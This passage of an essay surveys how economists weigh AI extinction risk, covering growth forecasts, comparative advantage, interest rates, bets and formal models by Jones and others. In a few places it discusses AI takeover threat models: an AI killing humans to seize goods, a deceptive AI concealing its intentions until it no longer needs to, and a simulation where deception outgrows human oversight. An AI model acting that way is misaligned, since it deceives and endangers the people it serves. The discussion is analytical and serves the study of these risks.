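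The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen about a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a tenfold increase in population produces explosive growth. Cowen called it "far too much a one-factor model." He said the world's effective population had already grown a great deal, and many fields had become less innovative.

Bottlenecks slow production because every stage has to work, but destruction may need only one method to succeed. Regulation wouldn't slow a terrorist releasing an engineered virus, for example. Bottlenecks do make it harder for an AI to take over. Cowen points out that without general-purpose humanoid robots, people still have to do most physical work, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. But this protection weakens as robots improve. Cowen also says the revolution has already arrived in coding, which is a large part of AI research. Recursive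 self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, may therefore face fewer bottlenecks than the rest of the economy, although it still needs chips and power.

### Surveys of economists

Karger and colleagues also ran the most detailed recent survey, between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, the same as Cowen. Typical government and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

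The economists arrived at this number even though, on average, they gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, to which they gave a 14% probability, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, automated researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% by mid-century.

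| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the extra point of growth would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050. But 3.5% growth is still hard to reconcile with the scenario, which removes the shortage of skilled labor, researchers and manual workers. An economist who gives that answer has to believe that law, energy and slow adoption would hold back most of the gains for two decades afterwards. The respondents did cite slow adoption and infrastructure, along with an aging population and the historical record. Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform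 it*. The survey had shown respondents historical data, and they may have anchored on it, meaning that their forecasts stayed too close to those figures.

The economists were also unsure. Their typical range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, and Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The sample also has weaknesses. Those who answered were younger and more likely to be European than the invited group as a whole, so the researchers reweighted the responses. Only two respondents were in the category of well-known economists.

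Economists are divided on jobs as well. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, described in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in employment, five expected net losses and three expected net gains.

These figures don't measure what economists think about extinction. Karger and colleagues' main questions were about growth, productivity, work and wealth. An economist who thought there was a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050 could still give a median forecast of 2.5%, because a median doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are.

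### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may someday be better than people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. His reason is comparative advantage, which means being better at one thing *relative to the other things you could be doing*. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from his deals.

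In Smith's example, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, and a human doctor can produce $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

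This depends on computing power being limited. Some technologists answer that it will become almost free. Smith replies that a society with so much AI would be extremely rich and would keep finding more valuable uses for it, so diverting AI to lesser tasks would mean giving up more and more value.

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that comparative advantage guarantees people *something* useful to do but doesn't set their wages. An extension of Smith's example illustrates this. Suppose an AI appointment is worth $1,000, as much as five human appointments, and computing power becomes so plentiful that the best other use of the amount needed for the appointment is worth only $500. Patients can then buy the AI appointment for $500, so the human doctor can't charge more than $100 for an appointment worth $200. If the best other use is worth $50, she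 can't charge more than $10, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine. Smith may be right that demand will keep the price of computing power high, but that forecast doesn't follow from comparative advantage.

Smith acknowledges that his argument fails if AI competes with people for the resources they need to live. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they also took up urban land and human care that had become more valuable in other uses, so their owners had them slaughtered. A shortage of chips protects human workers because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy and land, and the owners of AI could bid up the price of both until ordinary people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks most governments would prevent this. He also doubts that energy will be the only constraint, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four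 years. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for some limit on data centers, an unusual position for a self-described techno-optimist.

Comparative advantage also assumes that the parties trade. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post responding to Cowen, starts with a textbook market in which everyone has some goods and exchanges them at market prices. It then lets one participant, a superintelligent AI, kill the others and take their goods before trading starts. An AI that owns 60 of the 100 units of goods ends up with a bundle worth 60 if it trades and with all 100 if it kills the others. Because the model assumes that more is always better, the AI never loses by killing everyone else.

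The result is close to trivial, since seizure in this model is free and always works. But it shows that ordinary trade models assume there is no violence, so they aren't evidence that violence won't happen. A commenter on the post noted that the model leaves out production, and that an AI might do better by keeping people alive to work. It would if people produced more for the AI than it could get from the land and energy that sustain them, a condition the horses didn't meet. The remaining reasons for peace are law and the risk of losing a fight, which Hanson emphasizes.

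### Adapting as the threat grows

Economists also expect people to respond. When a product starts causing harm, customers leave, insurers raise their prices, engineers look for the fault and legislators eventually take notice. A forecast that assumes everyone's behavior will stay the same will overstate the harm.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution who blogs as The Grumpy Economist, made this case on a 2026 podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Early airplanes were dangerous, he argued, and people made them safe by fixing problems as they arose. Tractors displaced farm workers, who found other jobs. He would likewise respond to problems with AI "if and when they occur."

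Cochrane was criticizing a statement that economists and AI researchers had released on July 13. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists 16 Nobel laureates among more than 200 signers, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed too. By the time Forbes (2026) covered it, nearly 1,800 people had endorsed it. The signers agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and much faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to understand and steer the change. Cochrane thinks it's foolish to steer something while admitting that nobody understands it. Anton Korinek, an organizer of the statement who is on leave at Anthropic, answers that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt,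 while AI may give them a few years.

Much of this dispute is about how fast problems grow compared with how fast institutions respond. If institutions take three years to respond, a problem that doubles every three years will be twice as large by then, while one that doubles every four months will be about 500 times as large. Bottlenecks support Cochrane's argument because slow adoption delays the economic harms as well as the benefits.

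The evidence on jobs so far mostly supports him, except for young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but an "AI employment gap" of 19% for young workers. An earlier version of the research found a relative decline of 13% in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to firms' adoption of AI, so the cause remains in doubt.

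The statement shows that economists disagree, but it's weaker evidence of a split over growth than the list of signers suggests. Acemoglu signed it, and so did Cowen, according to the podcast's host. They estimate AI's effect at 0.07 and 0.5 percentage points a year, respectively. Because its claims are only about what AI "may" and "could" do, someone who expects slow change can sign without contradiction. The signers differ from Cochrane mainly on whether to prepare before the effects show up in the statistics. They single out large-scale job displacement as the danger and don't mention extinction.

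Adaptation is a weaker defense against extinction than against unemployment, because people have to survive a mistake to learn from it. Engineers could study plane crashes because each crash killed few people beyond those on board. Small AI failures could give the same kind of warning if they come first and people act on them. But safety advocates worry about a system that behaves well until it no longer has to, and its first obvious failure might come too late to learn from. Cochrane himself worries more about "unknown unknowns" than about cyberattacks, and waiting for visible problems works worst against those dangers.

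### The demand for a formal model

Economists trust an argument more when it is written as equations, because other people can then see which assumption produces the result and compare it with data. Arguments for AI catastrophe are usually long, made in words rather than equations, and about something that has never happened, so economists tend to discount them. Cowen, who had already complained that he could find no formal paper on the risk, said on the EconTalk podcast in May 2023 that "there isn't a single model done."

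That was an overstatement even then, if probabilistic models count. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the case for catastrophe into steps and given each a probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns his breakdown into a software model and extends it. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used a similar model to reach a best estimate of about 1.6%, and argued that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

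Bates argues that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. If nine of ten equally plausible sets of assumptions give a risk of 1% and the other gives 60%, the median is 1% but the average is 6.9%. He is right that the typical case looks much safer than the average, but a decision based on expected value still depends on the average.

Cowen wanted a testable model. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a LessWrong discussion, drew several answers. One participant built a simple simulation in which alignment at first improves, then collapses once AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. The participant sent it to Cowen and reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

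Another participant doubted that the request made sense, arguing that ten million years ago nobody could have built a testable model in which the descendants of chimpanzees threatened the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. The modeler would have had to speculate about the invention of weapons. Like Nielsen's paradoxes, this argument explains why evidence is missing but does not provide any.

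A third participant offered $300 for a model of a narrower question, how quickly the returns to self-improvement diminish. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore patches are full. A compiler, the program that turns source code into software, can repeatedly recompile itself to run more efficiently, but the gains soon run out. Both improve themselves, and verbal argument alone can't settle which of them AI research resembles. Cowen's demand is useful here because measurements of AI research could in principle distinguish them.

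The complaint that no models exist is out of date, now that Growiec and Prettner's paper and others have weighed growth against extinction. The complaint that nobody can test these models against a past catastrophe still holds and always will. Cowen is also selective about how much weight he gives to formal models. He rejects Jones's published mathematical growth model because he doesn't believe its main assumption. That is fair, but it means that a published model of AI risk alone probably wouldn't have changed his mind.

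### Cowen's doubts about economic intuition

The bottleneck and comparative advantage arguments both belong to a tradition called marginalism, in which economists value a thing by asking what one more unit of it is worth. Water is cheaper than diamonds, although we need it to live, because most people already have plenty and an extra glass adds little. An economist reasons the same way when asking what one more unit of intelligence would add when laboratories are scarce.

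Cowen (2026), in *The Marginal Revolution*, argues that this kind of intuition is losing its hold on economics. His main example is finance. In the 1960s economists developed a model in which shares that rise and fall with the market must offer higher returns, because investors dislike risk. In 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that this measure of risk did not explain returns. Researchers have since turned to machine learning, and one model with 360,000 factors, too many for anyone to have an intuition about, reduces pricing errors by 54.8% relative to a standard six-factor model. Cowen suggests that economists' intuitions may never have been very strong, and that economists treated them as a security blanket.

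Kling, in *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, sees a reversal of Tjalling Koopmans's victory over economists who collected indicators such as pig-iron production. Koopmans attacked them in 1947 for practicing "measurement without theory," and his side won for the rest of the century. Kling describes marginalism as an exercise in logic and says language models find patterns that are only sometimes logical. A commenter on his post argued that Cowen had mistaken a change in who does the computation for a change in who does the thinking. The blog post *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) is harsher and accuses Cowen of giving up on understanding the world.

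If Cowen is right, economists should put less trust in their intuition that change will be gradual, including his own forecast of 2.5%. The example of finance shows that a simple and appealing theory can fail in a field where economists have some of their best data, though it doesn't refute the bottleneck argument, which may well be correct about growth. Machine learning could replace intuition in finance because traders generate new prices every second. Nobody has data like that on AI catastrophes, so economists who think about extinction still have to rely on the kind of intuition Cowen now distrusts.

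## What do market prices and bets say about AI catastrophe?

Investors back their forecasts with money, so Cowen prefers market prices to anyone's intuition about AI. If AI were likely to kill everyone, he argues, people who saw this early could make trades that would pay off as others became alarmed, and those trades would move prices in the meantime. Prices have stayed fairly calm, which he treats as evidence against catastrophe. He also takes the fact that few safety advocates have made such trades as a sign that they don't quite believe their own forecasts.

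### Cowen's challenge

In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a Marginal Revolution post, Cowen addressed effective altruists, a movement of people who use evidence and probabilities to decide how to do the most good. Many of them worry about AI. He praised their mastery of subjects from animal welfare to asteroid risk, but wrote that he had never met one who understood finance equally well. When he asked whether they had thought about shorting the market, which means betting that prices will fall, they quickly made excuses. Some said they didn't want to gamble, although a short position would be a hedge for anyone with their views. Others asked what use money would be at the end of the world. He found it embarrassing that people who like prediction markets were ignoring market prices, which gave their predictions "zero support."

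The trade Cowen recommends uses put options, which give the holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price before a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and usually expires worthless, but it can pay many times its cost in a crash. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's money in ordinary investments. He argued that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the puts would pay off before everyone died. He gives no credit for owning shares that went up, since shares earn a normal return even for people whose theories are wrong.

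Some safety advocates told him there would be no period of alarm, because a deceptive AI would hide its intentions until the end. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he answered that this implies twenty more years of events and debate will persuade no additional investors. He asked why anyone should already hold this view if further evidence will never persuade more people of it. It's a good question, but it assumes that investors who become convinced of the danger will sell, and they may not if they expect AI companies to make enormous profits first.

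The argument intensified again on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on X that AI could end humanity. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the post had over 150 million views within two days. A week later, Cowen (2026), in *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices*, quoted Williams's observation that shares in cybersecurity firms had moved much more in 2020–22 and 2022–23, when nobody connected the moves with extinction. Cowen welcomed this as concrete data instead of "scare stories."

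However, these share prices are hard to interpret. More AI-assisted attacks would increase demand for security, but AI that could do the defensive work cheaply would hurt the firms that sell it, and the two effects could cancel out. Cowen also wrote that he was more pessimistic than the numbers implied. By his own standard, he should trade on that view, but he didn't mention doing so.

### A boom before the end

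Yglesias answered the challenge on September 10, predicting that Cowen would not like the answer. Safety advocates had given Yglesias mostly bullish investment advice. He had profited from their advice to buy stock in the chip maker Nvidia, and would have profited from their advice to take a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Some recommend buying large amounts of out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay off if the market rises sharply. They base their policy proposals on the possibility of extinction, but the prospect of rapid AI progress matters more for their investments. He wrote that, for an investor, the opposite of the safety view is that AI is "all a bubble."

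Tom Chivers, a science journalist whom Cowen quoted in August, made a similar argument. He thinks shorting would be a terrible idea because his median expectation is an enormous economic boom, and that it would be pointless in the less likely case where AI kills everyone.

A rising stock market is compatible with a great deal of fear about AI. Suppose a share index stands at 100, and an investor expects it to reach 300 in ten years if AI goes well and zero if AI kills everyone. If the investor puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the index's expected value is 270. At 50%, it is still 150, so the investor should hold shares in either case.

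Cowen's puts partly escape this objection because they don't require selling any shares. Whether they are worth buying depends on how pessimistic the buyer is. Suppose a one-year put costs $1 and pays $50 in a crash, and ordinary causes produce such a crash in 1% of years. The put then returns 50 cents on average, less than its price, because investors tend to overpay for protection against crashes. If a buyer also sees a 20% chance of AI catastrophe over the next twenty years, and thinks a crash would come first in half of those cases, that adds about half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a crash. The average return rises to 75 cents, which is still less than the put costs.

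For someone who sees a 40% chance of catastrophe within ten years, the same calculation adds two points a year, and the put returns $1.50. So Cowen's challenge has force against the most pessimistic safety advocates, at least if they expect some warning. People buy insurance that loses money on average, but they want it to pay out when money is especially useful. Cowen once suggested sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the last few years before a catastrophe, but that is a weak reason to call someone irrational for not buying puts.

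The stock market could also crash because AI falls short of expectations. Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, reported that the Nasdaq had fallen 8% since its peak on October 6, and argued that AI would bring the market down. An investor who had bought puts out of fear of superintelligence would also profit from a crash caused by disappointment with AI.

Share prices respond to fears about AI, but mostly within particular industries. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that early in 2026 software shares were a third below their recent peak because investors feared AI would work too well, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies stayed just below its record. In February, a Citrini Research post about a hypothetical AI-driven financial crisis in 2028, with unemployment above 10%, briefly unsettled Wall Street. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s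 latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes Cowen as saying that very little in the post was "based on sound macroeconomics."

Cowen reacted similarly when Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July, writing in The Free Press that he didn't find the loss particularly worrying. He may be right both times, but he is using his own judgment to decide which price movements matter, and safety advocates can do the same.

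### Interest rates under boom and doom

The bond market offers a better test, because a boom and a catastrophe should both push interest rates up. In *Wednesday assorted links*, Cowen (2026) linked to a post on X with this argument, apparently a reply to Yglesias. According to the post, investors would have no reason to lend at 5% if the only possibilities were soaring share prices and nobody left to repay the loan.

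Economists have a standard model for this. It concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, and gives roughly

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year even if nothing else changes. Consumption grows at a yearly rate of g, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra dollar. The yearly chance of extinction is δ.

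The equation gives the interest rate r at which a loan is just worth making. A lender gives up one dollar today and gets 1 + r dollars next year. Each of those dollars is worth less to her by a fraction ρ because she is impatient, by about γg because she expects to be richer, and by δ because she may be dead. If these terms are small, the interest makes up for them when r is about ρ + γg + δ.

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, three cases look like this:

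| Case | Impatience | Growth term | Extinction term | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth of 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Explosive growth of 20% | 1% | 20% | 0% | 21% |
| Ordinary growth with a 5% yearly extinction risk | 1% | 1.5% | 5% | 7.5% |

If γ is 2, the rate in the explosive case rises to 41%. People who expect to be rich soon want to borrow and spend now, and people who expect to die soon see little point in saving. Either expectation makes lenders scarce, so borrowers pay higher rates.

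Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in January 2023. They observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They also put researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of when such AI would arrive into a standard growth model, which produced substantially higher rates than the market's. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting forecasts that it would arrive within ten years.

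Cowen introduced the study in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). His excerpt includes an estimate that if investors are wrong, there is easily $1 trillion to be made in US Treasury bonds alone. A fund that was sure they were wrong could sell borrowed bonds now and buy them back at a lower price once rates rose. A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years loses about 26% of its value if its rate rises by one percentage point. The fund could profit long before any extinction if other investors changed their minds in time.

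The later paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, adds evidence from many countries. It uses surveys of expected inflation to calculate long-term real rates, and finds that these rates are higher where people expect faster growth. This supports the growth term of the equation. Nobody has comparable data on countries whose citizens expected extinction, so the δ term depends on theory. That theory may be wrong about behavior, since people who fear extinction might keep saving for retirement out of habit, or because savings will matter only if the world survives.

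*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), on Marginal Revolution, questions the growth term too, arguing that its effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means cheaper versions of the goods people already buy, an extra dollar matters less in the future. But if AI creates new goods, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to a person's life, people have a strong reason to save for them, which pushes interest rates down.

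Another model suggests that AI could affect interest rates more than the equation implies. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete for wealth because their wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated labor they control. One-year interest rates then rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without competition. If this model is right, the absence of high rates is stronger evidence that investors don't expect such AI soon.

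### What low rates can rule out

A 5% yearly risk of extinction is an extreme assumption, since it leaves humanity only a 21% chance of lasting thirty years. Most safety advocates have lower estimates, and a smaller risk spread over decades has a small effect on interest rates.

Suppose a bond pays once, after *T* years, and there is a chance *q* that the payment will be worthless by then because AI has either killed everyone or made them so rich that they don't need the money. The model treats these outcomes alike, and the yearly interest rate rises by −ln(1 − *q*)/*T*.

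| Chance that the payment is worthless | Rise in the 10-year real rate | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The finding about very short timelines holds up well. If most investors saw a 50% chance of either outcome within ten years, ten-year real rates would be about seven points higher than otherwise, and they plainly aren't. But a 10% chance of extinction over thirty years would add only about 0.4 points. Even Alexander's 2023 estimate of 33% would add just 1.3 points if the risk were spread over the same period.

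Ordinary economic forces move interest rates by more than that. The thirty-year real rate on US government bonds was about 4% around 2000, fell below zero during the pandemic, and was back to about 1.5% when Chow and colleagues published their post. The 5% in the post Cowen linked in September 2026 is approximate and not adjusted for inflation. If investors expect inflation of a little over 2%, the real rate is now between 2.5% and 3%.

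So the rate has risen by at least a point since the study. In the model, rates would rise by one point if investors came to see an additional 26% chance of boom or doom within thirty years, but the actual rise could have other causes. Large government deficits, bond sales by central banks, and corporate borrowing to build data centers also raise rates, while retirement saving in aging countries and foreign demand for safe assets lower them. With all of these changing at once, nobody can isolate the effect on bond prices of investors fearing a 10% chance of extinction, and Cowen is wrong to treat the absence of that fear from prices as strong evidence.

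It is also unclear how many investors have thought about extinction. A trader who is convinced it will happen can't collect afterwards, and needs enough capital to hold a losing position for years if others are slow to agree. Ordinary people can rarely borrow for thirty years at the government's rate to spend the money now. The COVID pandemic shows that investors can be slow to react even when the facts are public. The S&P 500 closed at a record on February 19, 2020, weeks after China had locked down Wuhan, and then lost about a third of its value in five weeks. People who had bought puts in January did very well, which supports Cowen's advice, but January prices were a poor guide to the danger.

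### Betting on the end of the world

Caplan prefers direct bets because each concerns a single stated question. His best-known bet is with Yudkowsky. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for consumer prices, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030 (GMT). For the bet, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on that date.

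A normal bet on extinction would be useless to the pessimist, who could never collect. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist can solve this by paying in advance. The pessimist gets money to spend now and repays a larger sum if the world doesn't end. But the pessimist has to spend the money to benefit, because setting it aside for repayment gains almost nothing. The optimist also has to trust someone who expects to be dead to keep enough savings to repay.

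The chance of doom at which Yudkowsky would break even on the bet depends on what he could earn on the $100 over thirteen years. If he earned nothing, he would break even at 50%, since he gets $100 for certain and would have to repay $200 half the time. If he could earn 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129, and he would break even at 35%. With a 5% return it would grow to about $189, and he would break even at 6%. With any return above 5.5%, he should take the money even if he is certain the world will survive. We therefore can't infer much about his p(doom) from his accepting the bet unless we know what else he could do with the money.

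Caplan later made a bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world is still here in 2030. Because less time was left, doubling the money implied a higher interest rate than in the first bet, about 12% a year if six years remained. Colbourn therefore had to be more worried, or shorter of cash, than the first bettor for the deal to make sense for him. Both bets are small enough that the publicity may have mattered more to everyone than the money.

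Prediction markets have similar problems. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* points out that traders in long-term contracts need to earn at least the risk-free interest rate. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens within ten years, and it trades at 10 cents. A trader who is sure that the disaster won't happen can tie up 90 cents for ten years to earn 10 cents, a return of about 1% a year. A government bond pays more, so the trader doesn't make the trade and the price remains at 10 cents, even if nobody believes the chance is that high.

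Traders lose no interest when they bet play money, but they also have less reason to be careful. The play-money market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists among its related questions two on whether AI will wipe out humanity by about 2030. Traders gave one a 7% chance and the other 12%, though the questions differ mainly in a clause that cancels the second in 2027.

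Bets on what AI can do are much easier to settle, and Caplan has in effect lost one. After ChatGPT got a D on his midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 took a midterm in March 2023 and got an A. Traders on the same play-money site later gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning. The loss matters for his larger argument because he had built a perfect public record by betting against dramatic claims, and within a few months he was wrong about one involving AI.

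A record of winning bets is weak evidence about rare disasters. A commenter at Econlib, where Caplan used to blog, compared his bets to a trading strategy that earns small, steady profits until a single loss wipes them out. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each decade, someone who always bets against it will probably never lose in their lifetime. The commenter would have been more impressed by winnings in a market where other bettors set the odds. Cowen has a similar complaint about bets, and thinks we can learn more from a person's whole portfolio.

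Two other bets are on large economic changes, which people would still be alive to measure. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan will owe Karnofsky, a prominent funder of AI safety work, $5,000 if AI causes either a dramatic boom or a collapse in world output by the end of 2044. Like the interest-rate equation, the bet groups boom and catastrophe together. Caplan expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. He is also the judge, so Karnofsky can win because of a collapse only if Caplan survives it.

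The other, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), has larger stakes. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two partners put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. They break even on average if the chance of that is 20%. They may want a higher chance, because they would collect only after the country had become much richer, when the winnings would matter less to them.

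## How much risk would the benefits of faster AI justify?

Someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still want to go ahead, because waiting would leave people poorer for longer and some would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Economists have tried to weigh these losses against the risk in formal models. The highest extinction risk worth accepting ranges from almost zero to over 90%, depending on the models' assumptions.

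### The cost of delay

Growth compounds, so a small difference in the rate matters a lot over a lifetime. US output per person is about $85,000 a year. If it grows 2% a year, it will reach about $229,000 in today's money after fifty years. At the 2.5% that Cowen expects with AI, it will reach about $292,000, or 28% more.

The $63,000 gap is the cost of never having the technology, and a delay costs much less. If growth stays at 2% for ten years and then rises to 2.5%, output per person after fifty years is about $278,000 a year, which is $14,000, or just under 5%, less than it would have been without the delay.

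Medicine is the most emotionally powerful part of the case. In a 2018 conversation with Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen said that happiness surveys understate the value of wealth because they leave out the dead, including people who died because nobody had invented the right drug. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients a delayed cure would have saved, whereas the victims of a dangerous product are known and can sue.

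Cowen also argued that growth in rich countries helps poor ones, which export goods to them and adopt their technology. He worried that the United States didn't know how to pay off its public debt and that slow growth would wreck the budget. If the debt equals one year's output and the government borrows only to pay interest at 2.5% after inflation, then after fifty years the debt is 128% of output if the economy grows at 2%, but still 100% if it grows at 2.5%. However, faster growth tends to raise interest rates. If the rate also rose by half a point, the debt would again reach about 128%, and AI would then help the budget only through higher tax revenue or cheaper public services.

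Finally, AI might reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. That would make delay risky in itself.

### Cowen's ethics of growth

Cowen's 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments* gives this case a moral foundation. He argues that we should maximize the rate of *sustainable* economic growth while respecting human rights. He compares a healthy economy to the "Crusonia plant," Frank Knight's imaginary crop that keeps growing forever without further effort. Cowen says we would all be in extreme poverty if our ancestors had accepted growth one percentage point lower for the past thousand years.

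The argument requires that people in the distant future count as much as people today. Economists usually discount later benefits, which makes sense for a company's cash flow, but Cowen thinks the right discount rate for well-being is about zero. He points out that at 5% or 7% a year, a nickel today can be worth more than the survival of the world in a few hundred years.

This premise makes growth very important, but it makes preventing extinction even more important. Wiblin asked why anyone who believed it would try to speed growth up rather than make sure it never stopped. Cowen replied that his standard is "sustainable" growth, which excludes growth that ends in collapse. He also thinks growth and stability usually go together, because poor societies are easier to conquer and less able to cope with drought. He said that earlier drafts of his book had much more on existential risk, and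 that he cut it because other books had covered the subject, not because he had changed his mind.

His forecasts in the same interview allow a rough comparison. He expects humanity to last for centuries but not 50,000 years, and thinks life could become about twice as good as it is now. If AI doubled the value of every year for the next 500 years, that future would be worth 1,000 of today's years, and a one-year delay would lose one of them. So if future people count fully, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points, and a ten-year delay when it lowers it by more than one point.

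Cowen could answer that a delay might not lower the risk, or might raise it by letting China get ahead. That's a fair objection to particular policies, but it doesn't depend on the value of growth.

Cowen was more cautious about genetic engineering. When Wiblin asked about using it to redesign human personalities, Cowen said most people should be deeply agnostic and "also somewhat worried." He reasoned that if civilization is doing fairly well by historical standards, an event that might matter more than nuclear weapons should make us more worried than cheerful. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI.

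### Jones's gamble

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives the trade-off a formal treatment. He is the Stanford economist whose growth model Cowen rejected, and a journal published the paper in 2024. In his simplest model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society has to choose when to stop, and it should continue as long as

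δ × v ≤ g

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk, the expected loss of life from a year of use is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so the AI is worth using. If the risk is 2%, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, and society should switch the AI off immediately.

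At a 1% risk, society still has to stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. A rich person has more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. How quickly this happens depends on γ from the interest-rate equation, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value. If γ is 2, someone twice as rich gets only a quarter as much benefit from an extra dollar. Society stops when *v* reaches 10.

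| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The difference between the rows comes from the shape of the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into well-being. When γ is 1, well-being keeps rising without limit as people get richer, though ever more slowly. When γ is above 1, it has a ceiling. For γ = 2, Jones's formula is

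u = 7 − 1/c

where *c* is consumption compared with today's American average. An average American now has a well-being of 6, and one with infinite wealth would have 7. Being dead counts as 0. A person in that position has little reason to risk a 6 to get a 7.

Poorer people would reasonably accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption improves their lives more. Jones notes that this holds within the United States as well as between countries. It complicates the argument for both sides of the debate, since the people deciding how fast to build AI are among the richest in history.

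### Why longer lives matter so much

In Jones's other model, society must either adopt AI and immediately face a one-time extinction risk, or never adopt it and continue with ordinary growth of 2%. He calculates the highest risk at which adopting AI is still the better choice.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
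|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
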